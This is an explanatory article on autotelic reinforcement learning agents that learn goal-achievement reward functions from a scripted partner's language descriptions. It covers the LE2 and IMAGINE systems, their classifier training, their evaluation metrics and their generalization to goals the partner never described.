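# Learning goal-achievement rewards from a social partner's descriptions in autotelic agents

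## Agents that set their own goals, and the partner who describes what they did

An autotelic agent is a learning program that chooses its own goals, tries to reach them and rewards itself when it succeeds. The word joins the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, goal). Researchers build such agents, mostly in simulation, in the hope that one program will learn many skills without an engineer defining each in advance. The program can easily pick a goal, if only at random, but giving it a way to tell whether it has reached that goal is harder.

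Lair, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning*, proposed that agents learn goal-achievement rewards from language. A social partner, meaning a person or program that watches the agent, describes what the agent did. The agent trains a classifier on these descriptions, and the classifier then supplies the rewards.

### A goal with no reward attached

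In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built Playground, a small, flat simulated world in which every scene holds three objects out of 32 types, including dogs, cacti, sofas and water. The agent is a hand that can move, grasp things, make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and make plants grow by bringing them water. It perceives the scene as a list of numbers that give each object's type, position, colour and size, and whether the hand is holding it.

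Suppose the agent adopts the goal "grow red plant", moves around more or less at random, and happens to bring water to a red cactus. The cactus grows, and a few numbers in the list change. Other numbers change at the same time, and nothing in the list shows which changes the sentence refers to. Without some link between the sentence and the numbers, the agent has no reason to repeat what it did.

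In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the reward normally comes from outside the agent. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a number. It adjusts its policy, the function that maps states to actions, to collect more reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. An agent that has to grasp a red cat might receive 1 when its gripper closes on the cat and 0 at every other step. Over many episodes, the movements that lead to the cat become more frequent.

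In typical applications, the task designer fixes the reward beforehand, as Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. In chess, for example, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent receives only the numbers and has no access to the function that produces them, as Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. This hardly matters for a single fixed task, but an agent that keeps choosing new goals needs the function itself to score its behaviour against whichever goal it has just picked.

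The framework is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the policy takes both the state and the current goal as input, so one policy covers many goals. In a scene with a red cat on the left and water on the right, the hand should move left for the goal "grasp red cat" and right, to fetch the water, for "grow red plant". The survey by Colas and colleagues defines a goal as a compact representation paired with a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards the goal. In its simplest form, this function, R(s, g), returns 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 if not. One state can satisfy several goals at once. If the hand is holding a red cat next to a green cactus, R returns 1 for "grasp red cat" and "grasp any red thing", and 0 for "grasp green cactus".

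For some goals, an engineer can write the reward function R in one line. If the goal is to put a box at a certain spot, R returns 1 whenever the box is within a set distance of that spot. Language goals, which are expressed as sentences, are harder. "Grasp any red thing" specifies no target position, and very different scenes satisfy it, so R has to be a classifier that decides whether a state fits the sentence. Either someone writes that classifier or the agent learns it. The survey counts any agent that selects its own goals as autotelic, even if engineers wrote its reward function, and treats learning the function as a further step.

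In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning, which helps show how much depends on R. They point out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself; its meaning comes from the behaviours it ranks above others. Similarly, "Grow red plant" is a string of words, and its meaning for the agent is the set of states that R accepts. If R accepts states in which the hand merely carries water near a plant, the agent will learn to do that when it pursues the goal "Grow red plant".

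### Learning from the goal one did not pursue

Rewards of 0 and 1 are hard to learn from at first. An untrained agent almost never grows a plant by accident, so it receives only zeros in nearly every episode and learns almost nothing from them. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated how severe this difficulty can be with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to reach a randomly chosen target row. (The reward was −1 until success and 0 after it, but the difficulty is the same.) A standard algorithm solved the problem for rows of up to 13 bits. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an exploring agent will practically never reach the right one.

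Their remedy was to replay a stored episode as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. They compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. With this addition, the same algorithm solved the bit problem for rows of up to 50 bits.

In the world of cats and cacti, an agent might set out to "grow red plant" but bump into the red cat and grasp it instead. The episode earns 0 for "grow red plant". With hindsight relabelling, the agent also stores the episode under the goal "grasp red cat", for which it earns 1, so the policy gains an example of how to grasp a cat. Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal influences what the agent does but not how the world responds. The technique requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions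 chosen in pursuit of a different goal. Researchers still use it. *GCHR* (2025) builds on it to make goal-conditioned agents learn from less experience, and *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) applies it to an older family of learning systems.

For relabelling, Andrychowicz and colleagues assume a mapping that returns, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. This assumption is much safer for box positions, which can be read directly from the state, than for language goals, which require somebody to look at the final state and produce a true description of it. A partner who describes outcomes therefore provides material for relabelling as well as for the classifier.

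The agent can also replay an episode under goals that nobody mentioned at the time, by running R on the stored states. This is efficient, but a faulty R then gives wrong rewards for the substituted goals as well as for the goal the agent pursued.

### Descriptions and instructions

An instruction tells the agent what to do before the episode, while a description states afterwards what the agent achieved. The same words, such as "grasp red cat", can serve as either. To give an instruction, the speaker must have a task in mind, and somebody must still tell the agent afterwards whether it succeeded. The speaker can give a description without having a task in mind or knowing what the agent was attempting. The description is true of the final state whatever the agent was attempting, and the agent can use it to train its classifier and keep it as a goal for later.

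Colas and colleagues argue in the Playground paper that such after-the-fact feedback is easier for people to give, especially when nobody knows in advance what is possible and so can't list instructions. That is plausible, but they did not test it, because a program played the partner in their experiments.

*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (2021) gives better evidence that agents can learn from descriptions alone, though its design is somewhat different. Nguyen, Misra and colleagues gave an agent a request, let it act, and had a simulated teacher describe the route it took. An untrained agent asked to go to a bathroom door might instead be told that it had walked through the living room towards the pool table. The agent then trained on the route paired with this description, treating the description as a request that the route had fulfilled.

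The agent in Nguyen and colleagues' study learned from fewer episodes than agents that received numerical rewards. It needed roughly five to nine times as many episodes as agents that learned from demonstrations to reach comparable success, but its teacher did not have to know how to operate its controls. The agent did not choose its own goals, and it trained its policy directly on the descriptions, without a reward classifier. Nguyen and colleagues state that the method requires descriptions and requests to come from similar language. An autotelic agent that adopts its partner's sentences as goals meets that condition almost automatically.

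*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses "description" in a different sense, to mean a statement about what is valuable, for example that green mushrooms tend to be tasty. In its model, instructions work better than descriptions for an agent that acts once under close supervision, but descriptions work better for one that will act alone for longer. That comparison concerns advice about rewards and does not carry over to reports of what an agent has just done.

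The first agents to learn from a partner's descriptions, LE2 from Lair and colleagues and IMAGINE from the Playground paper, had a scripted partner, code that reads the true state of the simulation and lists the matching sentences. For the sentences on the script's list, the experimenter has therefore written the reward function, and the agent merely copies it. Lair and colleagues acknowledge that their partner has knowledge the agent lacks, and suggest that a person could in theory take its place. The agent still ends up with its own function, which it can run on any stored state without the partner present. This function also returns answers for sentences the partner never uttered, though only experiments can show whether those answers are any good.

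### Where the idea came from

The approach grew out of developmental robotics, which uses robots and simulated agents to model how children learn. Much of that field follows Piaget, who stressed that children set their own goals and learn from the physical world. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) want to add Vygotsky's view that higher mental abilities begin as exchanges with other people. Caregivers guide and explain what a child is doing, and the child gradually takes over that speech, first aloud and then silently. A learned reward is a modest version of this, in which the agent learns from its partner's descriptions to judge for itself whether it has achieved a goal.

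The Playground paper also appeals to how parents talk, arguing that they rarely give a command and then a reward. Studies of children only partly support the idea of a partner who describes results. Tomasello and Kruger (1992), in *Joint attention on actions*, observed 24 children at 15 and 21 months and found that mothers most often used a verb before the action took place. *Parent‐Reported Relations Between Vocabulary and Motor Development in Infancy* cites work in which caregivers fit their words to an action under way ("Are you walking?"). These habits differ from command and reward, but they also differ from describing results at the end, so the parallel with children is better taken as inspiration for the method than as evidence for it.

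### Counting the errors

A learned reward function can reward an agent for a goal it did not achieve, which is a false positive, or withhold the reward for a goal it did achieve, which is a false negative. Researchers also use "false negative" for a training example labelled "not achieved" when the agent did achieve the goal. In an invented example, 100 judgements, each about one final state and one language goal, are compared with the truth, which a program can read directly from a simulation.

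| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward is 1 | 15 | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| Learned reward is 0 | 5 (false negatives) | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The classifier is right 85 times out of 100, but one that always outputs 0 would be right 80 times. Most goals are unmet in most states, so accuracy is high even for a classifier that never grants a reward. Precision is the share of granted rewards that are correct, 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real achievements that are rewarded, 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The classifier that always outputs 0 has a recall of zero, and researchers by convention set its F1 to zero.

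F1 depends on the number of correct rewards and the sum of false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A classifier with 15 correct rewards, 5 false positives and 10 false negatives would also score 0.67. The two classifiers could affect an agent's training very differently, because one more often rewards the wrong behaviour and the other more often fails to reward the right behaviour. Lair and colleagues computed F1 on recent experience that they had kept out of the classifier's training, which is sound practice, but they averaged only over goals that the agent had already discovered. The score therefore doesn't measure how the classifier handles a sentence it has never encountered.

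Sentences the agent has not heard matter most if it is supposed to go beyond its partner. If the partner has described "grasp red cat" and "grow green dog", the agent can put together "grow red cat", and the learned reward function will return 0 or 1 for it even with no basis for the answer. Correctly interpreting such new combinations of known words is called systematic generalization, and the method's usefulness depends on how far it extends. If the partner leaves some achievements unmentioned, the reward function may learn to mark them as not achieved. For an impossible goal, such as growing a lamp, the only possible error is a false positive.

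Another open question is who can play the partner outside a simulation, where no script can read the true state. Trained captioning models, large language models and human annotators are all candidates, but each will make mistakes that a script does not. A partner who only describes what the agent did is also not yet a teacher. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) calls for agents that keep choosing their own goals while a tutor influences the choice. An agent could learn an excellent reward from descriptions and still not be teachable in that sense.

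## How descriptions become a reward function

LE2 and IMAGINE use almost the same training loop, and both train the classifier while the agent is still learning to act. They differ in how they encode sentences and in the kind of classifier.

### One episode, worked by hand

At the start of an episode, the agent picks a goal from the sentences its partner has already used. There are none in the first episodes, so the agent feeds its policy a vector of random numbers instead. It acts for a fixed number of steps and stores each one. The partner then returns every sentence on its list that is true of the final state. IMAGINE's partner phrases these as "you grasp red cat", and the agent deletes the "you" to obtain a goal.

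Each description yields a positive example, consisting of the episode's final state, the sentence and the label 1. A classifier trained only on positives could fit them perfectly by answering 1 to everything, but the partner normally doesn't mention what the agent failed to do. Lair and colleagues therefore infer negatives from the goals the partner leaves out. If G_d is the set of goals the partner has described so far, and G_a is the set it describes after this episode, then every goal in G_d − G_a becomes an inferred negative, with the label 0. IMAGINE uses the same method.

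Take an invented episode in a cut-down Playground, where the partner's whole list has five sentences and the agent already knows them all. The scene holds a red cat, a blue lion and some food. The agent's goal is "grow blue lion", but its hand closes on the cat and is still holding it, on the right of the scene, when the episode ends. The partner returns "you grasp red cat" and "you grasp any red thing". The agent adds five rows to its training data:

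| State | Goal | Label | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| final state | grasp red cat | 1 | described |
| final state | grasp any red thing | 1 | described |
| final state | grow blue lion | 0 | inferred |
| final state | grasp green sofa | 0 | inferred |
| final state | go top left | 0 | inferred |

The goal that the agent was pursuing is treated like any other. "Grow blue lion" and "grasp green sofa" both get a 0 because the partner didn't mention them. The classifier learns little from the sofa row, since there was no sofa in the scene. The lion row is more useful because the lion was there but hadn't grown. In the full Playground, where a scene holds three objects out of 32 types, a large share of the inferred negatives must be easy ones like the sofa row.

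The agent retrains the classifier periodically. In IMAGINE, it does so every 1,200 episodes and stops training early once F1 on held-out recent episodes has not improved for ten rounds. The classifier stays fixed between updates, so if the partner first describes a goal just after an update, the classifier is not trained on any examples of that goal for more than a thousand episodes.

The classifier supplies the rewards for training the policy. For each stored step, the IMAGINE agent runs the classifier on 40 candidate goals to find some that the state satisfies, and half of the time it replaces the step's original goal with one of these where it can. A step near the end of the cat episode can then count as a success at "grasp red cat". The reward on that step comes from the classifier, even though the partner has described that episode. The classifier has trained only on the final states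 of episodes, but replay also applies it to states from the middle of them. Colas and colleagues tested how well it handles such states by training it on final states and scoring it on states from any point in other episodes.

### Far more failures than successes

Most goals are unmet at the end of most episodes, so negative examples accumulate. Lair and colleagues report that negatives made up as much as 95% of the examples for some goals. A classifier that always outputs 0 for such a goal is rarely wrong, so learning to recognize success would reduce its error only slightly. Examples of old goals also outnumber those of new ones. The agent masters easy goals first and collects thousands of examples of them, while a goal it has just reached by luck has one positive example and may not get another for a long time.

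Both agents correct for this when they select training data. LE2 draws similar numbers of examples for each goal where it can, and ensures that at least 20% of the sample is positive. IMAGINE trains on batches of 512 examples. Each batch includes at least one example of every known goal, and 20% of the examples for each goal are positive.

The correction also makes the classifier overestimate the chance that a goal has been achieved. Suppose a goal is achieved in 5% of states, so the odds are 1 to 19, but the classifier trains on data in which the odds are 1 to 4. Its estimated odds will then be 4.75 times too high. If it grants a reward whenever it estimates the chance at above one half, it will reward any state in which the true chance is above roughly 17%. This should do little damage in a simulation with perfect labels, because in nearly every state the goal is either clearly achieved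 or clearly not. It would produce more false positives where the labels or the observations are noisy.

### LE2: an arm, two sticks and 51 sentences

Lair and colleagues tested LE2 on a simulated flat robot arm with three joints and a gripper. The scene contains two sticks and two toys, and the arm can pick up each toy only with the matching stick. The partner's list has 51 sentences, from "Shift the hand to the right" to "Grasp the magnet" and "Move the magnet to the bottom right area". Whether some of these have been achieved depends on where things were at the start, so the classifier's input includes both the current state and how far that state has changed since the episode began.

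LE2 represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors, which it looks up in GloVe, a ready-made table. Averaging discards word order, which is harmless here because no two of the 51 sentences use the same words in a different order. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Lair and colleagues chose it because it trained quickly and did well with few examples in preliminary tests.

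The agent prefers goals whose pursuit tends to draw descriptions it has rarely received. For each possible target, it estimates how often pursuing that target leads to each description, divides each frequency by the number of times it has received the description, and adds up the results. As an invented example, suppose that when the agent tries to grasp the magnetic stick, it succeeds half of the time, and one time in ten it also grasps the magnet. If it has received the first description 20 times and the second twice, the target scores 0.5/20 + 0.1/2, or 0.075. "Shift the hand to the right", which always succeeds but which the partner has described a thousand times, scores 0.001. Nguyen and colleagues say their own method of learning from descriptions leaves two problems open: how to behave so that the teacher says something useful, and how to connect what the teacher says to the behaviour.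 LE2's rule for choosing targets addresses the first, and the classifier addresses the second.

Lair and colleagues compared the agent that learned its reward with an otherwise similar agent that received the true reward from the simulation. Every 600 episodes they used the true reward to measure success on all 51 goals, including those the agent had not yet discovered. The agent with the true reward reached an average success rate of up to 98%. The agent with the learned reward learned the easier half of the goals about as quickly and the harder half more slowly, but eventually mastered almost all of them. The delay seems to come from the classifier's early mistakes. In one run, the agent began to succeed at moving the magnet to the bottom right soon after the classifier had learned to recognise success at that goal. This is only one goal in one run, but it makes sense, since the agent can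 hardly learn to do something its reward function doesn't recognise.

For this reason, the classifier's average quality matters less than its quality on the weakest goals. When Lair and colleagues pooled the judgements on all known goals, precision and recall looked almost perfect from the start of training. When they instead computed both measures for each goal and then averaged across goals, the classifier needed around 80,000 episodes to reach that level.

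The pooled test set contained the same proportion of examples for each goal, so common goals did not have more examples than rare ones. They could still dominate pooled recall by having more successes. In a hypothetical test set with 100 states for each of two goals, the hand has moved right in 50 of the first goal's states, and the classifier recognises all 50. The arm has grasped the magnet in 2 of the second goal's states, and the classifier misses both. Pooled recall is 50 out of 52, or 0.96. The average of the two recalls is only 0.5, and an agent trying to grasp the magnet would receive no reward for doing so.

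### IMAGINE: one judgement per object

Playground has ten kinds of animal, ten of plant, ten of furniture, and two supplies, food and water. Its grammar has three verbs. "Go" takes a zone such as "bottom left", while "grasp" and "grow" take a colour or "any", followed by a type of object or a category ("grasp green sofa", "grow any animal"). The grammar also allows the pattern "any red thing". Colas and colleagues count 256 achievable goals and keep 64 of them out of the partner's descriptions to test systematic generalization. Researchers still use the environment. *WorldLLM* (2025) runs on a text version that describes the state in words, so the agent doesn't need to connect sentences with numbers.

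As Lair and colleagues had suggested, IMAGINE trains the language part of its system for the task instead of using a ready-made one. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time, turns the goal into a vector of 100 numbers. IMAGINE trains the LSTM together with the reward function, so the reward function's classification errors also change how the agent encodes words.

The reward function then judges the objects one at a time. For each object i it takes a list of numbers, s_i, which describes the object and the hand and how both have changed since the start of the episode. A small network converts the goal vector into a second list, α, of the same length as s_i, with every entry between 0 and 1. The function multiplies the two lists entry by entry (written ⊙), so that α works as a set of dials that turn each feature up or down depending on the sentence. This is the gated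 attention. Another network, NN, takes the result and returns the probability that this object satisfies the goal. With three objects, the whole function is

R(s, g) = OR( NN(s₁ ⊙ α), NN(s₂ ⊙ α), NN(s₃ ⊙ α) )

where OR gives 1 if the largest of the three probabilities is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the goal is "grasp red cat" and the probabilities are 0.93, 0.04 and 0.02, the reward is 1. An ordinary OR would block the training signal, which has to pass backwards from the final answer to the networks that produced it, so Colas and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate OR and used that.

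The same neural network judges every object, so what it learns about a cat in the first position also holds for a cat in the third, and the order of the objects makes no difference. The reward function reached an F1 of 0.98 on the goals that the partner described. A flat version, which applied attention to the whole scene at once instead of judging each object separately, reached only 0.60 on the same data, which Colas and colleagues considered too low to train a policy on. They built the division into objects into the model by hand, and the simulation provides the objects already separated, so the 0.98 partly reflects how well the design suits Playground.

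The weights that the reward function gives to its input features can be inspected after training, and some are unexpected. For a "grow" goal, it gives a high weight to the change in the object's size, and for "go top" it gives a high weight to the height of the hand. For a goal that names a dog, however, it gives a low weight to the "dog" entry and high weights to the other object types. An object of the wrong type then produces a large value and a dog produces a value near zero, so NN can tell them apart just as well as if the weights were reversed.

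The OR also limits the function to goals that a single object can satisfy. It can't represent "grasp the cat and grow the lion", or a relation between two objects such as "put the cat next to the sofa", because NN processes each object separately. Playground's grammar has no such sentences, so the limit doesn't matter there.

Colas and colleagues also found that the reward function and the policy depend on each other about equally. They first trained the classifier separately, on 50,000 episodes of random movement, and it did poorly because some goals had hardly any positive examples. A hand that moves at random seldom grows an animal, for example, so the partner seldom describes one growing. The 0.98 comes from 50,000 episodes collected with an agent that had already been learning. As the policy improves, the partner has more to describe, and the classifier improves too.

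An agent that learned its reward function during training reached about the same success as one that had a finished reward function from the beginning. This comparison is weaker than the one for LE2, however. Using the true reward would have made training about 18 times slower, because the program could not check many goals at once, so the agent with the supposedly perfect reward used a well-trained classifier instead. The result indicates that learning the reward along the way reduces success little compared with having it in advance. It doesn't measure the gap between the learned reward and the true one, although that gap was probably small, given an F1 of 0.98 on these goals.

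### What the script supplies

Colas and colleagues assume three things about the partner: its sentences are always true, it mentions everything on its list that the agent achieved, and it is there after every episode. The inferred negatives depend on the second assumption. If the partner in the worked episode had said only "you grasp red cat", the agent would have stored a state in which it was holding a red cat with the description "grasp any red thing" and the label 0. They later relaxed the second and third assumptions, and the agent still performed fairly well. They did not relax the assumption that the partner's sentences are always true, and a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked why.

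The partner's complete descriptions are unlike ordinary speech. When the hand holds a red cat, Playground's grammar allows seven true sentences about that fact alone: the agent has grasped a red cat, any cat, a red animal, any animal, a red living thing, any living thing and any red thing. Two of these are test goals, so the partner says the other five every time, whereas a person would probably say "you've got the cat".

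The scripted partner also always uses the same words for the same thing. It never says "kitten" for "cat" or "pick up" for "grasp", so the agent can treat each distinct sentence as a distinct goal. If the partner spoke freely, the agent would store "pick up red cat" and "grasp red cat" as separate goals. Whenever the partner said "grasp red cat", the subtraction would mark "pick up red cat" as not achieved, which would be a false negative even though the partner's description was true and complete.

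The simulation also helps before the episode begins. Once the agent has chosen "grasp red lion", the simulation makes sure that a red lion is in the scene. If the simulation instead chose three of the 32 types at random and gave each one of three colours, a red lion would appear in only about one scene in 32, and the agent would waste most of its attempts. Whoever lays out the objects therefore has to know the agent's goal, which the partner doesn't need to know to describe an outcome.

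As Sigaud and colleagues point out, a partner influences which goals the agent learns to represent by describing some interactions and not others. In LE2 and IMAGINE, the experimenters decided what would be described once, when they wrote the list of descriptions. The state also contains the features that the descriptions refer to, such as colour, type and size. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper by Colas and colleagues called the environment "quite simplistic" and asked for a richer grammar, but recommended accepting the paper.

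### Would anyone give feedback this way?

An agent that follows instructions can also learn its reward function. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) trained a reward function alongside the policy, but used a dataset that experts supplied. LE2 and IMAGINE instead gather their data as they explore. A partner who describes outcomes does not have to prepare demonstrations or a list of tasks.

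One NeurIPS reviewer asked Colas and colleagues for a real problem in which a person is available to label the goals an agent has reached, but not to say whether it has reached the goal it was set. This is a good objection, because somebody who has watched an episode closely enough to describe it could usually also say whether the agent reached its goal, which is less work.

An agent can arguably work out from a complete description whether it reached its goal. In the worked episode, the agent learned that it had failed to grow the blue lion, although the partner didn't know that this was the goal. It also learned four other things about the same state. A plain "no" would have given it one row of training data instead of five, and no example of success. Early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, an agent that received only verdicts would collect mostly examples of failure. It would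 also have to tell the partner each goal, because an autotelic agent chooses its own.

This reply depends largely on the partner describing everything the agent achieved. If a person says only "you grasped the cat", the agent knows that it grasped the cat but can only guess whether the lion has grown. If the person answers "no, the lion hasn't grown", the agent has a certain negative example. LE2's partner never gives such negatives, and IMAGINE's gave them only in a test in which it no longer mentioned everything the agent had achieved. With people who speak briefly, it may make sense to take positive examples from descriptions and reliable negatives from occasional verdicts.

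Later theoretical work requires less of the partner. In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024), the agent receives a request and acts, and a teacher then supplies the one instruction that best fits what it did. The agent receives no reward and never sees a correct response. Asking a person for one fitting sentence per episode is much more realistic than asking for a full inventory, but LE2's subtraction would then turn every other true sentence into a false negative.

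Descriptions make the most sense with an unfamiliar device, because its owner can't yet give it useful instructions but can describe what it has just done. Home assistants suit this approach well, since the people who live with them see the results anyway. Lair's thesis, *Langage et Apprentissage en Interaction pour des Assistants Numériques Autonomes* (2021), proposes a learning assistant for home automation. However, its language module interprets users' requests, so it is closer to following instructions than to learning from descriptions of what has happened.

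## Tests on goals the partner never described

LE2 pursues only goals that its partner has described. IMAGINE can also make up goals, and it then relies on its reward function to judge sentences it has no training examples for. To test how well this works, Colas and colleagues used the 64 achievable goals they had kept out of the partner's descriptions. The simulation can still check whether these sentences are true.

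### New sentences from old words

IMAGINE generates new goals by swapping words. When two known sentences differ in exactly one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree", it can then form "grow green tree". The idea comes from construction grammar, a theory in which children first imitate whole phrases and then discover which words can fill the same slot. The rule doesn't use the words' meanings, so it also produces "go bottom top" and "grow red lamp".

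Once the partner has described all the other 192 goals, the rule yields 136 new sentences, including 56 of the 64 held-out goals. The remaining eight contain "flower", a word the partner never uses. When imagination is on, the agent draws half of its goals from the described sentences and half from the imagined ones. It can also use imagined goals in hindsight relabelling, so a tree that happened to grow in an old episode can count as a success at "grow green tree".

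The agent does not train its reward function on imagined sentences. If it did, it would label every held-out goal "not achieved" in every episode, because it infers negatives from the sentences the partner leaves out, and the partner never mentions these goals. The reward function's outputs for imagined goals therefore depend entirely on what it has learned from other sentences.

### Five types of generalization

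Colas and colleagues chose the held-out goals to test five types of generalization. The last two columns give their assessment of the reward function and the policy before the agent has practised any imagined goals.

| What is new | Example | Goals | Reward function | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour with object | grasp red tree | 4 | good | excellent |
| The word itself | grasp red flower | 8 | fails | fails |
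| Verb with category | grasp any animal | 4 | good | excellent |
| Verb with object | grasp any fly | 4 | good | excellent |
| Verb with objects that respond differently | grow any cactus | 44 | good | partial |

Before being tested on "grasp red tree", the agent has heard about other red things and about trees of other colors. For "grasp any animal", nothing in an object's features marks it as an animal, so the agent has to learn the category from sentences about growing animals and apply it to grasping. The partner has described flies growing but never the agent grasping one, while for plants it has described the agent grasping them but never a named plant growing. Plants are harder because, unlike animals, they don't grow when given food.

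Both the reward function and the policy fail on the flower goals. Flowers appear in the scenes, but the agent has never encountered the word. A learner could still make some progress on "grasp red flower" by relying on "red" or by inferring that the unknown word probably names the one object that has no name yet. IMAGINE does neither, and the unfamiliar word seems to disrupt how its language network encodes the rest of the sentence. The word-swapping rule can't help because it has no sentence containing "flower" to draw on.

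### How large the drop is

The object-based reward function's F1 fell from 0.98 on the described goals to 0.64 on the held-out goals. The standard deviation across runs on the held-out goals was 0.22, so the function worked fairly well on new sentences in some runs and poorly in others. The flat network's F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.22. This comparison doesn't isolate generalization, because the flat network was already poor at the goals it had trained on. Even so, it kept little more than a third of its score on the new goals, while the object-based network kept about two thirds.

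The unknown word explains only part of the drop, because new combinations of familiar words also lowered the object-based network's score. Even if the network scored zero on all eight flower goals, its average on the other 56 would be about 0.73, still well below 0.98.

The policy succeeded at 95% of its attempts on described goals. On held-out goals, its success rate was 51% if the agent never imagined goals and 76% if it did. The 51% is roughly what one would expect from the mix of goals, since an agent that always succeeded at the twelve easier goals, succeeded half the time with plants and never succeeded with flowers would average 53%.

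Most of the benefit of imagining goals must have come from the 44 goals about growing plants. Even if success at the twelve easier goals had risen from 0 to 1, the average would have gone up by only 0.19, less than the observed 0.25. The flower goals can't have contributed much, since the agent could neither imagine nor judge them.

### Learning to water plants

Before it imagines any goals, an agent told to grow a plant brings it food or water about equally often. This is a sensible guess from its experience with animals, but food has no effect on a plant. No policy could do better without more experience, because nothing the agent has learned about animals indicates that plants are different.

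Then the agent begins to set itself goals such as "grow red cactus". When it brings food, the cactus stays the same size and the reward function returns 0. When it brings water, the cactus grows and the function returns 1. The agent trains on these rewards and gradually brings water more often and food less often. Colas and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation. The partner has not described a cactus growing or said which attempts succeeded.

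The paper's statement that the agent is "never told" it could grow plants is probably a little too strong. "Grow any red thing" is not among the 64 held-out goals, and it is true whenever a red cactus grows, so by the rules of the grammar the partner should say it. The reward function would then have positive examples of growing plants, although under a sentence that doesn't name a plant. It would still have to connect growth with the word "cactus", but that is a smaller step than working out from animals alone that plants can grow.

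### Does the reward generalize better than the policy?

Recognizing that a plant has grown is easier than making it grow. The reward function can use an increase in the object's size as evidence, as it does for animals, but the policy has to have learned what makes plants in particular grow. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues turned this into a general explanation of why training on additional goals improves the policy: a reward function that generalizes is easier to learn than a policy that does. If the reward function failed in the same cases as the policy, practice would not correct the policy's errors.

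Several control experiments fit this explanation. When the agent practised random strings of known words instead of imagined goals, its success on held-out goals did not improve significantly, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training on more varied input. In another condition, the agent could imagine only about half of the usual goals. It still beat an agent without imagination, both on plant goals it had imagined and on those it had not. It did about equally well on the two, so what it learned from watering a cactus apparently carried over to roses.

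The policy also has to be able to use the rewards. When a flat policy was trained with the same object-based reward function, its success rate on held-out goals was 0.15 with imagined goals and 0.17 without. The flat policy reached only 0.40 on the described goals, so it may have been too weak to benefit from any additional training.

There is also evidence against the explanation in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper on the same agent. Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) looked at each type of generalization separately and reported that the reward function seemed to generalize less well than the policy, most clearly for new pairs of colour and object and for grasping flies. They caution that they measured F1 on episodes from a different training run. F1 and success rate are also different quantities, so an F1 of 0.64 and a success rate of 0.51 do not show whether the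 reward function or the policy generalizes better.

I would not take the reviewer's explanation as a claim about averages, then.

 

Practice adds little on goals such as "grasp red tree", where the policy already succeeds. It helps more with plants, because the agent tries both food and water and the reward function can distinguish the results. The agent was also lucky that its first guess worked half of the time, since a good reward function is of little use if the agent never succeeds by chance. *From Language to Goals* (2019) describes this difficulty in simulated houses. It tested a learned language reward on new combinations of objects and locations, and included a version with extra guidance to show how hard it remains to learn the behaviour even when the reward is right.

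A direct test would be to train the policy twice on the same imagined goals, once with the learned reward and once with the true one. Colas and colleagues varied which goals the agent imagined, but not the quality of the reward it received for them.

### Beyond 256 sentences

Playground makes generalization easier in ways that a real setting wouldn't. The set of goals is small, and "red" and "tree" already correspond to different parts of the agent's input. An agent working from camera images would first have to learn to separate color from object type. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the method would transfer to BabyAI, an existing simulated world for agents that follow instructions, but the paper has no such experiment.

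A further weakness of the F1 scores on held-out goals is that Colas and colleagues computed them on episodes from a separate, already trained policy. They warn that the scores may therefore not reflect how the reward function generalizes while the agent is learning. A trained policy probably produces fewer near misses than a learner does, and near misses are where a wrong reward would do harm.

The companion paper by Karch and colleagues took a first step towards richer sentences by giving the reward function pairs of objects instead of single ones and adding goals such as grasping something that was initially to the right of a dog. F1 on held-out two-object goals was 0.97, but there were only two such goals, so the result shows little beyond the design's ability to represent relations.

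*Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers* (Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2021) went much further, with 2,672 sentences about position and time. "Grasp thing left of cat" refers to an object by its position, and "was grasp red cat" means that the agent held the red cat earlier but has since let go. The classifier therefore has to consider the whole episode, not just its final state. A scripted bot generated about 57,000 episodes, and no agent trained on the classifier's rewards, so the study tests only the classifier.

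They first held out 15% of the sentences at random. The best models were transformers that kept a separate representation of each object. These scored an F1 of about 1.0 on simple sentences, 0.96 on sentences about either position or time, and 0.89 on sentences that combined the two. Models that merged all the objects at each moment into one vector did worse, consistent with the flat network's poor results in Playground.

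A random split is a fairly easy test, however, because a model tested on a new sentence about "right of" will have seen many others in training. Karch and colleagues therefore also removed whole combinations of words from training. The best models coped with new pairs of colour and object, such as "red cat", and with growing plants. Scores dropped when the models had to interpret "right of" after training on "right most" and "left of", or to put a familiar relation or verb into the past tense. Scores on these harder tests also varied widely between runs of the same model.

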